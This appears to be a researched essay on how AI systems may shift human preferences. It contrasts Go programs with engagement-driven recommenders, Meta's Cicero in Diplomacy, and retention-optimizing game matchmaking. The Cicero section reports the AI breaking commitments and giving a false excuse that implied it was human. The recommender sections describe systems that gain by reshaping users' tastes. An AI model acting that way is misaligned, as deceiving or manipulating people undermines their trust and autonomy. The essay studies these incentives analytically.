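# Preference change from game-playing AI and from engagement-optimizing recommender systems

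## Fixed objectives, human-dependent objectives and preference shift

AI systems can change their users, and may change what they want as well as what they know. In his 2018 Atlantic article *How the Enlightenment Ends*, former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger named three areas of concern about AI, one of which was that "in achieving intended goals, AI may change human thought processes and human values." This concern applies to systems that work as their makers intended.

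Kissinger's example was Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to control more territory than their opponent. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the world's best players with moves that no human had conceived. Kissinger argued that people used to play Go for "varied, layered purposes", which included learning strategies that might serve them elsewhere in life as well as winning. In his view, AlphaGo's only purpose was to win, and by learning to do so in its own way it had changed the nature of the game and its impact.

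If he was right and Go players now care more about winning and less about whatever else the game used to teach, AlphaGo gained nothing from the change. Its training rewarded won games, and the rules of Go determine who has won, regardless of what players value. During self-play, the program practices against itself, without a human opponent. So the example leaves open whether an AI system could benefit from changing people's values. Evidence from Go would have to show whether the players' values changed at all, since a player who copies AlphaGo's openings may only have learned that they are good.

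Kissinger went on to ask whether a "single-minded insistence on prevailing" is characteristic of all AI. In a sense it is, because most trained systems act to increase one quantity, but that quantity differs between systems. For software that picks the videos or posts a person sees, it is usually measured from that person's behavior, so a change in the person can raise it.

### What systems maximize

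An objective, or score, is the quantity that engineers train or tune a system to maximize. People choose the objective for both Go programs and video feeds, and the system finds ways to achieve it, although Kissinger wrote that AI "establishes its own objectives". A fixed objective does not depend on what the system's users want or do. The standard example is winning at Go. A human-dependent objective is based on people's responses, such as clicks, viewing time or ratings.

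Human-dependent objectives are most familiar from recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders the items a person sees on a social network, a shop or a streaming service. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process. The platform removes items that break its rules, then draws a pool of candidates from what may be billions of items. It gives each candidate a score that estimates the value of showing it to this user at this moment, and finally adjusts the order, for instance to avoid repetition. In the traditional design, the score is a weighted sum of predictions of how likely the user is to click, like or share.

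These measured uses of a service are called engagement, and many platforms disclose that they maximize it. Moehring and colleagues report that X ranks posts by predicted likes, reposts and replies, while Facebook and Instagram predict how likely people are to tap or watch. TikTok's two key metrics are retention (whether users come back) and time spent. Services that sell advertising maximize engagement because more time spent brings in more revenue.

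Systems also differ in how far ahead they optimize. A myopic system maximizes the immediate response and ignores later effects. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that pursuing the best immediate feedback can lead to worse results later. A long-horizon system maximizes the total response over many steps, usually through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and learns to favor the actions that bring the largest total reward. *PrefRec* (2022) calls this method particularly suitable for recommendation because it optimizes long-term goals from experience. Go programs also use reinforcement learning, so they differ from recommenders in their reward, not their learning method.

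### What clicks reveal about preferences

A preference shift is a change in what a person wants or values. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) define a preference as any mental process, reflective or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking. They contrast preferences with cognitive states, which represent how the world is. Their definition is deliberately broad, and their account of automatic motives includes habits. A narrower definition is more useful for judging how AI systems affect people, because someone may open an app forty times a day out of habit and wish they didn't.

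A viewer who watched no cooking videos in January and watches ten a week by June may have come to enjoy cooking, which would be a preference shift. But her click log would look the same if she still wanted the same things and had only learned that one channel is good, if she noticed the videos because they now sit at the top of her screen, or if she pressed play every evening out of routine.

Data from Netflix give some idea of how much recommendations can affect viewing through attention and information. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) modeled the choices of two million US users across about 7,000 titles to separate the effect of a recommendation from the appeal of the title. Recommending a title to an average user tripled the chance that the user would watch it. Zielnicki and colleagues interpret this increase as the result of users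 considering the title in the first place and learning something about its quality, which doesn't require a change in their tastes.

They then compared a user who receives a recommendation for a title with an average user who does not. The first user is much more likely to watch, and 51.3% of the gap arose because Netflix recommends titles to people who were already inclined to watch them. Another 41.9% arose because a recommendation has a larger effect on those people than on the average user. The remaining 6.8% was the plain effect of exposure. Viewing therefore reflects both prior taste and the recommender's effect, so it should not be read as a measure of taste alone. The model lets tastes drift with a user's viewing history, but it does not establish whether watching a program changes a taste or only reveals one.

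People also engage with things they dislike. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in a 2018 note quoted by Moehring and colleagues that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the platform's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content." The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a summary of one explanation, a model in which a person's impulsive self does much of the consuming while their reflective self holds their long-term values. In this model, a platform can satisfy the impulsive self for hours and leave the reflective self worse off.

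Franklin and colleagues draw on a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, which shows that an observer who sees only behavior cannot work out both what a person wants and how rationally the person pursues it, unless the observer makes assumptions about what people ought to want. Asking people helps, though they may misreport their preferences and the wording of a question can sway the answer. Good evidence of a preference shift therefore needs something besides engagement, such as survey answers or the choices people make after the recommendations stop.

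### How a system can change people

Side-effect influence is a change that a system causes in people but that does not raise the system's score. If AlphaGo changed what Go players value, it did so as a side effect. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) excludes such cases by defining a system as having an incentive to control a person's opinion only if its decision can affect its score by changing that opinion. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use a broader definition that includes side effects, partly because they doubt that accidental influence is generally harmless. Their doubt is reasonable, but the narrower definition is better for sorting cases because it separates systems whose scores rise because they change people from systems whose scores do not.

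A feedback loop can arise even in a myopic system. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes the steps. A user engages more with some kinds of content, and the recommender then shows more of them. This changes the user's beliefs and preferences, which makes their next choices more selective. The loop does not continue forever, because people have limited time and other sources of information. The software controls only the step from engagement to display, and the other steps depend on human psychology and society.

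*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, by Facebook researchers, gives the example of a user who is curious about videos that many would find objectionable and responds well to a few of them. The recommender learns this and in time shows little else, and the user may end up seeking out such videos and liking them. Engagement has gone up, although the system never selected a video for its effect on the user's later tastes. Some of what people call a feedback loop involves no change of taste. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) distinguishes the narrowing of what a system shows from the reinforcement of a user's interest through repeated exposure, and only the latter can be a preference shift.

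An influence incentive exists when a system's score would rise if it changed people. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender whose makers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can become more accurate by getting better at predicting its users or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. They call the incentive present if changing users would improve performance, hidden if the learning system behaves as though the incentive were absent, and pursued if the system acts on it. Even when the incentive is hidden, the system can still change users incidentally.

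A system can pursue an incentive without intention in the human sense, because training strengthens whatever raised the score. *Discovering Agents* (2022) suggests that a recommender influences people in a goal-directed way if it would adapt its recommendations to a change in how people respond to influence.

### A worked example

Suppose a recommender shows a user one item per round and its score is the number of clicks. Each item is either type A, which the user clicks with probability 0.5, or type B, which the user clicks with probability 0.3. After two showings of type B, the user comes to like it more, and the probability of a click on B rises to 0.8 and stays there.

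Over ten rounds, always showing A yields 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 expected clicks. Always showing B yields 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 in the first two rounds and 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 in the other eight, for a total of 7.0. In shorter runs, A yields more expected clicks for up to three rounds, and B yields more from four rounds on.

| Rounds | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
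| 4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

Showing B yields 0.2 fewer expected clicks in each of the first two rounds and 0.3 more in every round after that, so changing the user increases total expected clicks if there are at least four rounds. Carroll and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms, explaining that influence often takes time and means giving up other gains, so it is worthwhile only if the system's horizon is long enough to make up for them.

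A myopic system never finds this. In every round it compares 0.5 with 0.3 and shows A, so the user never sees B. A long-horizon system that has learned how the user responds will show B from the start. It is acting on an influence incentive, because it accepts the early loss for the sake of the later gain from changing the user's preferences.

If the myopic system occasionally shows a random item to gather data, two showings of B are enough to change the user. Once the system's estimates reflect that change, it will show B in every round, since 0.8 is higher than 0.5. The user ends up with the same preferences as before and the score per round is just as high, but this is a feedback loop because the user changed first and the system then adapted. If showing A also made the user fonder of jazz without affecting any clicks, that fondness would be a side effect.

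The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the change lasting and the user staying. If B were clickbait that drew clicks at first but later made people dislike the service, a longer horizon would count against it. The example also doesn't specify whether the rise from 0.3 to 0.8 reflects a new taste, a new belief about B or a new habit, and the score treats all three alike.

It is also not always clear which systems are myopic. Many recommenders pick one item at a time but base the choice on a prediction of some longer-run quantity. In 2016, for example, YouTube's system maximized viewing time over a whole session. Carroll and colleagues prove that if a company repeatedly deploys such a system and retrains it on the results, then under idealized conditions it converges on the behavior of a long-horizon system. In the example, a recommender that predicted ten-round totals could eventually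 reach 7.0, provided its data included some runs of B. Real platforms don't fully meet the proof's conditions, and as of 2024 Carroll and colleagues knew of no study of how much this weakens the effect.

A Go program has no counterpart to the rise from 0.3 to 0.8, because its score does not increase when a player comes to love the game or to care only about winning it. The program does give up stones early to gain territory later, over a horizon of often hundreds of moves, but it is investing only in positions on the board.

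### Three questions for every case

What goes into the system's score? A company's stated aims matter less than the quantity its engineers actually maximize, and over what period.

To determine whether people's preferences changed, a study has to separate preferences from beliefs, attention and habits, and follow the same individuals over time. Krueger and colleagues point out that a news outlet with inflammatory content may attract users with extreme views and drive moderate ones away, making its average user more extreme without changing anyone's mind.

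Whether a system gained from a change in people's preferences is a separate question from whether it acted to cause that change. A higher score after the change shows only that the system gained, since a feedback loop would also produce a higher score. Evidence that it acted to cause the change would be that it adjusts its choices to how easily people can be influenced, or accepts a loss now that only the later change in people can make up for.

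## Go programs and the players who learn from them

Go is an unusually good place to see what happens to people who learn from a system with a fixed objective, because archives hold professional games move by move, some from the 1600s, and superhuman programs became available to players within about a year. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then one of the top players, by four games to one. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human choosing AlphaGo's most famous move, move 37 of the second game, at 1 in 10,000. Lee said the move convinced him AlphaGo was creative.

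### Training toward a win

Go has fixed rules and, in Dean's words, "a single reward at the end: win or lose." The 2016 AlphaGo first learned from game records to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against versions of itself. Its successor AlphaGo Zero used no human games, and AlphaZero applied the same method to Go, chess and shogi.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero start from random play and repeat one cycle. A neural network looks at a position, gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. A search uses those numbers to explore promising continuations, and the program favors the moves that the search examined most. After the game, training adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller for the positions that came up:

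(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

In this formula, z is the result for the player whose turn it was, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's estimate of that result. For each move a, p(a) is the probability the network assigns to it, and π(a) is the share of the search that went to it. The first part shrinks as the network predicts results better, and the second shrinks as p gets closer to π. The full formula has one more term, which keeps the network's internal weights small. A better network improves the search, so the next round of games is stronger.

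This calculation involves no people, and even the program's preferences among openings come only from game results. In chess, AlphaZero at first chooses almost evenly among the 20 opening moves that the rules allow, which gives an entropy (a measure of how varied the choices are) of 4.32 bits. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that a million training steps reduced this to 2.86 bits, roughly an even choice among seven moves. Recorded human play instead became more varied over five centuries, rising from 0.33 bits before 1800 to 1.87 by the end of the twentieth century.

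KataGo, the open-source program that many professionals now study, also learns from self-play. According to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, AlphaGo maximized its chance of winning and played safe once ahead, while KataGo also factors in the expected margin and keeps trying to extend its lead. The margin is still a count of points on the board, so the objective remains fixed.

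In its first stage of training, AlphaGo learned from records of human games, so its score depended on what people had played. But AlphaGo could not alter games that had already been recorded, so the previous point still holds.

A program's move can still unsettle a human opponent. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost a game to KataGo in July 2026 and told reporters that its third move had ruined his preparation and affected his state of mind. This may well have helped KataGo in that game, but KataGo could not have learned to aim for such an effect, because it had trained against copies of itself, which cannot be unsettled.

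### Whether players improved

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals, drawn from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. For each position, KataGo chose its own best move and simulated 10,000 game patterns, 58 billion in all, to estimate each side's chance of winning.

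The Decision Quality Index is 100 minus the gap between the win rate after KataGo's move and the win rate after the human's. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the human's gives 52%, the human's move scores 97. The Novelty Index is 60 minus the number of the first move that makes a game's sequence different from every earlier game in the database. A game that first differs at move 10 scores 50, and one that first differs at move 25 scores 35.

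Decision quality was comparatively flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, and novelty jumped as well. In a regression that controlled for the player and the move number, ordinary moves improved by about 0.60 percentage points of win rate and novel moves by about 1.11. Novel moves were 0.61 points worse than others before superhuman AI and only 0.09 points worse afterwards.

Professionals could have improved by memorizing KataGo's moves, so Shin and colleagues tested for this. Move quality still rose when they excluded the roughly 40% of human moves that matched the program's choice. It also rose for moves 21 to 50, which are hard to memorize because 99% of games have left all recorded sequences by move 21. Moves made just after an opponent departed from the program's line improved too. Finally, they added 600,000 moves from AI self-play to the database, dated just before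 superhuman AI arrived, so that moves copied from AI would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed. Memorization probably explains some of the improvement, especially in the opening, but given these tests, it is unlikely to explain all of it.

A second research group reached a similar result over a shorter period. Choi, Kim and colleagues presented *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. The accepted journal version, Choi, Kang and colleagues' *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2025), covers 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from 2015 through 2019. It compares play before and after the release in February 2017 of Leela, the first superhuman program that anyone could use. Before the release, the average professional move had a win probability 2.47 percentage points below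 that of the program's best move. Afterwards this gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Professionals are not allowed to consult a program during a match, so the improvement must come from what they had learned beforehand.

Professional Go players improved mainly by making fewer errors and by making their worst mistake of the game less severe. Choi and colleagues define an error as a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. In the conference version of their paper, errors fell by 0.15 to 0.50 per game. Players at every level improved, but younger and less skilled professionals gained more.

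Both studies compare the years before a date with the years after it, and the whole profession got access to the programs at about the same time, so anything else that changed around 2017 could have contributed to the results. Chess offers a better comparison because Western European players had chess computers from 1977 and Soviet players only from 1989. Choi and colleagues describe an earlier study by Gaessler and Piezunka that used this difference. Go has no such late group, but *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) gets somewhat closer by using the successive releases of two AI programs that gave Korean professionals different material to learn from.

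The measure of improvement may also be biased, because the program that rates players' moves is of the same kind that they study. If it has a blind spot, players who pick it up will appear to improve. This is a limited concern, because these programs beat every human without a handicap and so estimate who is winning much better than we do. The size of the effect is more open to dispute. The competitive player who blogs as TuesdayBornWhale (2025), in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, reads Shin and colleagues' data as showing that AI had only a minimal impact on human performance. The gain of well under one percentage point per move looks small, but a professional makes over a hundred moves in a typical game. Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the rise in novelty and whether the novelty then caused better decisions.

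### Whether openings converged

Players' openings became more alike after 2017, at least in the corners of the board, where games usually begin. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and recorded the first eight alternating moves in the first corner that players contested. For 15 years, the four most common patterns made up between 8% and 13% of play. After Leela's release, their share rose to as much as 37%. A pattern that professionals had almost never played became the most popular, at 18.7% of play.

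The same study reports that a concentration index, the sum of the squares of all the patterns' shares, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. This means the chance that two randomly chosen games have the same pattern rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20. Convergence was strongest among the highest-ranked players. In 2021 the ten most common patterns accounted for 66.8% of play among the highest-ranked tenth of professionals and 52.6% among the lowest-ranked tenth. Weaker players may have gained more in move quality because they had more mistakes to remove, while the best players were better able to work out how to follow up an opening that no program had explained.

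This is compatible with the rise in novelty. Shin and colleagues measure novelty by comparing a game with earlier ones, so a corner pattern can be new when it is first played and still appear in everyone's games the following year.

Over a longer period the change looks smaller. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied the first two moves of 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024. Diversity was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory, and rose moderately when the programs arrived. The mix of openings changed quickly in 2018, then went back to changing at its earlier rate. No new family of openings appeared. But two moves are a coarse measure of an opening, and one common family lost many of its later variations in the AI era. AI therefore seems to have had little effect on the first moves but to have reduced the variety of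 the moves that follow.

Professionals also copied authorities long before they could copy programs. Beheim describes a move with a respectable win rate that was gaining popularity until the great player Go Seigen criticized it in 1996. It vanished from professional play soon afterwards.

A change in style later in the game is harder to attribute to AI. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measure tension, which is high when one move can affect the fate of many groups of stones across the board. They treat the groups and disputed areas as a network and use KataGo to estimate how strongly each affects the others. Professionals since 2016 have tolerated more tension than their predecessors and come close to the programs' level. However, the increase began around 2008. Cerioli and colleagues connect this with early programs such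 as Crazy Stone, but those programs were far weaker than professionals, so it isn't obvious why professionals would have adopted their style. The sharp peak in tension between 2016 and 2019 is better evidence of AI's influence than the long upward trend.

### The best player and his teacher

Shin Jin-seo, nicknamed "Shintelligence", spends his mornings using KataGo, according to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026). The program marks its suggested move with a blue spot, and he rearranges the stones to try to understand the choice. "I constantly think about why AI chose a move," he says.

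Michelle Kim reported on this way of training for MIT Technology Review in February 2026. Dig.watch's summary, *How AI changed the way Go players think*, reports that professionals now reproduce the moves AI suggests instead of developing their own styles, and that Shin Jin-seo's moves match the program's more than 37% of the time. 羊城晚报 gives 37.5%, against an average of 28.5%. These numbers depend heavily on the method. Shin and colleagues found a match rate of about 40% across all the professionals in their data, most of whom never saw a superhuman program, but they counted only the first 60 moves. The nine-point gap between Shin Jin-seo and the average is therefore more informative than the 37.5% alone, though it partly reflects his strength, since a better player will find the program's move more often without having studied it.

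AI has also given more players access to training that used to depend on strong human teachers, and Fanatical Futurist credits this with helping more women climb the rankings. That is plausible and fits the finding that less skilled professionals gained more, but this evidence doesn't show how much of the women's progress is due to the programs.

In July 2026 Shin played KataGo in a best-of-three match in Seoul. He received a two-stone handicap in every game, a head start worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours of thinking time per game, plus a final 30-second countdown. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards, had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turn.

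| Date | Winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | KataGo | Shin resigned |
| July 19 | Shin | 4.5 points |
| July 21 | Shin | 11.5 points |

Shin won the match 2–1, earning 250 million won and a car, as 信報財經新聞 reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). His victory does not show that he is as strong as the program, because the handicap gave him a 99% chance of winning the deciding game before KataGo had placed a stone. In the second game, he chose a large, well-studied corner sequence to use up space on the board and leave KataGo less room to catch up. He played to win, which tells us little about values, because any professional would do the same with that much money at stake.

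### Better means or narrower ends

Lee Sedol retired three years after his defeat. "Before AI, we sought something greater," he told Kim, in a passage that the forum user towforce (2026) quoted in *Article*. He said he had learned Go as an art, but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art."

Lee's complaint is about what the game is for, and he does not deny that players have improved. In September 2026, the Korean reporter 장 quoted him in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* as saying that the difference between himself and Shin Jin-seo was like that between heaven and earth. In the same conversation, a Professor Lee, almost certainly Lee Sedol, said that Go shows how fast people's abilities grow when they study AI.

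Everything Lee says about how people play could be true even if no one's values changed. Suppose a player cares about winning and also about elegance, and would give up 2 percentage points of win probability to play an elegant move. In 2015 she believes that an elegant move and a plain one each give her a 50% chance of winning, so she plays the elegant one. In 2018 KataGo estimates that the elegant move gives her only a 47% chance. Adding 2 points for elegance makes it worth 49 to her, less than the plain move's 50, so she switches. Her play has become less elegant because the program corrected her belief about the elegant move's chance of winning, although she values elegance exactly as much as before.

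Years of training with win rates on the screen might instead have made her care less about elegance, so that she would give up only 1 point for it. She would make the same switch if elegance meant giving up 3 points, so no one could tell her from the first player by looking at game records. If both knew that elegance meant giving up 1.5 points, only the player whose values had stayed the same would choose it.

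*The dual edges of AI* interprets the convergence of openings as players putting the program's numbers above their own characteristics and preferences. That may accurately describe what they do in tournaments, but it doesn't settle whether a player's old style expressed a taste or only a mistaken belief about which moves were good. Most of the measured changes fit the simpler account, in which professionals always wanted to win and now know more about how. They also improved in positions they could not have memorized, as we would expect if they had learned something about the game.

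The population of players has also changed. If players who learned Go as an art retire and the newcomers have trained with programs since childhood, the profession may come to care less about art without any individual changing their mind. That cultural change would still matter, and AI might have caused it, but it would be a change in who plays and how they were raised.

Go did not have one settled purpose before 2016 either. Beheim notes that it has been a virtuous hobby for court aristocrats, a training tool for samurai, a living for professionals and a sport for fans. Tournaments had rewarded victory with prize money for decades. Lee's testimony is evidence that something valuable was lost, and he was in a very good position to notice, but he is one retired champion comparing the present with his own youth.

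Better evidence would come from asking the same players, over several years, to choose between elegant moves and stronger ones in games with nothing at stake, when they know how much weaker the elegant moves are. If players who take up AI training become less willing to choose the elegant moves, while comparable players who have not yet taken it up stay the same, that would be a preference shift. If both groups remain as willing as before and only their tournament moves change, they have learned better means to the same end. It is too late to run this test on the professionals of 2016, but it could still work with amateurs who are only starting to use the programs. For the professionals, researchers could check decades of game commentaries and interviews for a decline after 2016 in praise for beautiful but losing moves. If they found one, they could then check whether individual players had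 become less likely to praise such moves or the decline came only from new people writing.

Until someone does this, it is reasonable to conclude that Go programs changed players' beliefs, skills and opening habits, and that they may also have narrowed players' values, though this is unproven.

### What a fixed objective protects against

A fixed objective removes the incentive to influence people, so training doesn't reward KataGo for getting better at changing its students. More computing power makes it a stronger player, and any extra effect on people comes through their decision to study it. This is a substantial protection, however the argument about players' values turns out. It fails in games where an AI can raise its score by influencing what other people do.

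Go programs can have a large influence on how people play as a side effect, without any incentive to change it. They upset opening patterns that professionals had relied on for generations. Because so many players consult the same few programs, they get similar advice and drift toward similar play.

A fixed objective also gives no weight to anything its makers left out. Beheim observes that the programs' advice ignores elegance, excitement and how tiring a position is for a human to play, because the programs are built only to win. A student who asks KataGo for the best move learns only what wins, and may gradually stop asking about anything else. The choice between fixed objectives matters too, because students learn different habits from a program that plays safe once it is ahead than from one that fights for every point.

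A Go program's fixed objective does not reward it for changing players, but this protection does not extend to products built on the program. A company could build a Go tutor on KataGo and tune its lessons, praise and choice of opponents to keep subscribers coming back. The tutor would then be scored on its students' behavior, even though KataGo would still choose the moves.

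## Games in which the AI gains by influencing people

Diplomacy is a board game that players win largely by talking to one another. Seven players each command a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for 34 supply centers. Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then submit their orders at the same time. Promises aren't binding. A player who controls 18 centers wins outright, but units with equal support block each other, so it is hard to get far without another player's help.

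### How Cicero negotiates

Meta's Cicero was the first program to play Diplomacy at a human level. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown et al., 2022) explains that a program that learns the game only by playing against itself may develop habits that baffle human allies. Cicero therefore also learned from records of online games, including 12.9 million messages between players.

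Each turn, Cicero predicts what the other players will do. It assumes that each of them chooses a policy π, which gives a probability to every possible set of orders, so as to maximize

u(π) − λ D(π, τ)

Here u is the player's expected score, τ is the policy that a model trained on human games predicts from the board and the conversation so far, and D measures how far π departs from τ. The smaller λ is, the further the prediction π moves from typical human play toward whatever serves the player best. If England agrees to retreat, τ makes a retreat more likely, but the first term makes it less likely if retreating would badly hurt England. Cicero then looks for the orders that do best against these predictions, with a small bonus for orders that fit what it has said.

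A language model writes Cicero's messages, based partly on the orders Cicero plans for itself and a set of orders for the recipient. Cicero picks the recipient's orders from those the person is reasonably likely to play, choosing the set with the highest expected score for Cicero, and in effect asks the person to play them.

Cicero can also compare messages by their predicted effect on the recipient. It drafts eight, predicts the recipient's orders after each one and calculates its own expected score. Suppose Cicero's expected score is 0.20 of the total with France's support and 0.10 without it. A message that leaves the chance of support at 40% gives an expected score of 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.14, and one that raises the chance to 60% gives 0.16. If the best and worst drafts differ by at least 0.007, Cicero discards the bottom three and sends one of the others at random.

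Cicero therefore had an incentive to influence people but acted on it only weakly. Meta set this filter to apply about 15% of the time, mainly to stop Cicero from revealing its plans. The reinforcement learning that taught Cicero to evaluate positions included no conversations, because simulating them would have taken too much computation, so it never rewarded Cicero for becoming more persuasive. When evaluating a message, Cicero also accounted only for its effect on the current turn, not for its effect on the relationship over the rest of the game.

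### Whether Cicero persuaded or deceived people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. It averaged 25.8% of the score, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. These results alone do not show how much of its success came from negotiation rather than tactics.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured persuasion by asking players to enter their intended moves before each round of negotiation. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient made the suggested move without having planned it beforehand. Cicero won 20 of 24 games, but only 10.9% of its attempts to persuade humans succeeded, compared with 21.1% of humans' attempts to persuade each other. In separate games between copies of Cicero, the ability to send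 messages added at most an estimated 0.2 supply centers, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which presents software that lets any language model play the game, concludes from this work that Cicero won mainly through strategy. That seems right. The gap in persuasion is less certain, because players in the 2024 games knew that a bot was taking part, could usually identify it by the end, and may have discounted its suggestions. In Meta's league, the organizers did not tell players which games included an AI until the research was over.

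Researchers have also disagreed about Cicero's honesty. Bakhtin and colleagues call it "largely honest and helpful", while *AI Deception* (2023) accuses it of "premeditated deception". In one of that paper's examples, Cicero made a commitment it never intended to keep, and it won that game with more than twice the runner-up's territory. In another, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. After a ten-minute outage, it gave a false excuse that implied it was a human with a girlfriend.

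Cicero may have deceived people, but less often than human players do. Wongkamjan and colleagues detected broken commitments in 0.76% of its messages to humans, compared with 1.5% of messages between humans. These rates are rough, because only about half of the broken commitments their software flagged in a test sample were real.

Cicero's design probably explains some of the falsehoods. Its messages reflected the orders it planned for the current turn, but it revised the plan every time it sent or received a message. For later turns, it used a model that imitates human players, so an agreement to keep the peace for years had no strategic plan behind it. The girlfriend excuse was probably imitation too. Meta's researchers found that the language model invented details of a personal life because people in the training games often discussed theirs. As *AI Deception* points out, the excuse may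 still have helped Cicero by making the other player trust it more.

Cicero could gain from influencing its opponents without changing what they valued. It was enough for them to believe that it would cooperate or that a move was good for them. Their trust no longer helped it once a match ended, because usernames were hidden and the next game started afresh. Diplomacy players also expect their opponents to manipulate them, unlike people who ask a chatbot for advice. But the league's players had not specifically agreed to be manipulated by a machine.

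### Matchmaking that keeps people playing

In online video games, the matchmaking program, which chooses who plays whom, can have a human-dependent objective even though the rules for winning a match are fixed. Most matchmaking programs pair players of similar skill, on the assumption that people enjoy close games. In *EOMM*, Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) proposed pairing players so that as few as possible stop playing. The team included researchers from Electronic Arts (EA), who had data on how often players of one EA game stopped for at least a week after different runs of results.

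| Last three results | Players who then stopped for a week |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6–2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

For every possible pair of waiting players, the method uses skill ratings to estimate the chance of each result. A second model predicts how likely each player is to stop playing after a win, a loss or a draw. The method weights these risks by the chance of each result and adds them up to get the pair's combined risk. An algorithm then pairs everyone so that the total risk across all pairs is as low as possible.

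Take two strong players who have each just lost twice and two weak players who have each just won twice. Suppose that a strong player beats a weak one 80% of the time and that there are no draws. Skill-based matchmaking pairs strong with strong and weak with weak. Using the table, with 2.65% for the first row, the four risks add up to 2.65 + 5.1 + 3.7 + 4.9 = 16.35 percentage points. If each strong player meets a weak one instead, the total for each pair is

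0.8 × (2.65 + 4.9) + 0.2 × (5.1 + 3.7) = 7.8

and the total for all four is 15.6. The method would choose the lopsided matches, because a win does more to keep someone who has been losing than someone who has been winning. The weak players' winning streaks would probably end against opponents much better than they are.

Chen and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on 36.9 million matches played by 1.68 million people in the first half of 2016. With 500 players waiting, the method kept an average of 261.2 playing after one round, compared with 259.2 for skill-based pairing and 259.7 for random pairing. Across the pools of 200 to 500 players, it kept about 0.7% more players on average than skill-based pairing. In the smallest pool, of 100 players, skill-based pairing kept more players.

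They calculate that a 0.7% gain per round would compound to 15% over 20 rounds. This is optimistic because the simulation retained only about 52% of players in each round, and at that rate almost nobody would reach round 20. The simulation also counted players as lost if they did not start another match within eight hours, so it did not distinguish players who went to bed from players who quit. It used the same model to choose the pairs and to determine who stopped, so it could not reveal errors in how that model predicts human behavior.

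### What companies have tested and deployed

The EA paper reports no trial with live players and does not show that EA ever used the method. Other researchers have continued this work, including a team at the Chinese games company NetEase that proposed a framework called *EnMatch*. The paper *Level Up* uses data from a large games company to model each player's hidden level of engagement and how it changes, then matches players to maximize how much they play.

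The 2017 method accounts only for whether players will stop after the next match. The later model in Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei's *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* also accounts for how today's matches will change the mix of skill levels among the players who remain. According to INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026), the analysis of 5.4 million matches from the chess site Lichess found a 4% to 6% increase in engagement over skill-based matching. This gain was also modeled, not measured on Lichess users.

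*The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024), from Call of Duty publisher Activision, provides the best public evidence from a live game. In an experiment, Activision loosened skill matching for half of the shooting game's North American players for a month. Fewer of them came back within two weeks in every skill group except the top 10%, and players in the bottom 80% quit more matches partway through. In a separate test, tighter skill matching reduced quitting for 90% of players but made the game worse for the most skilled, and Activision did not adopt it.

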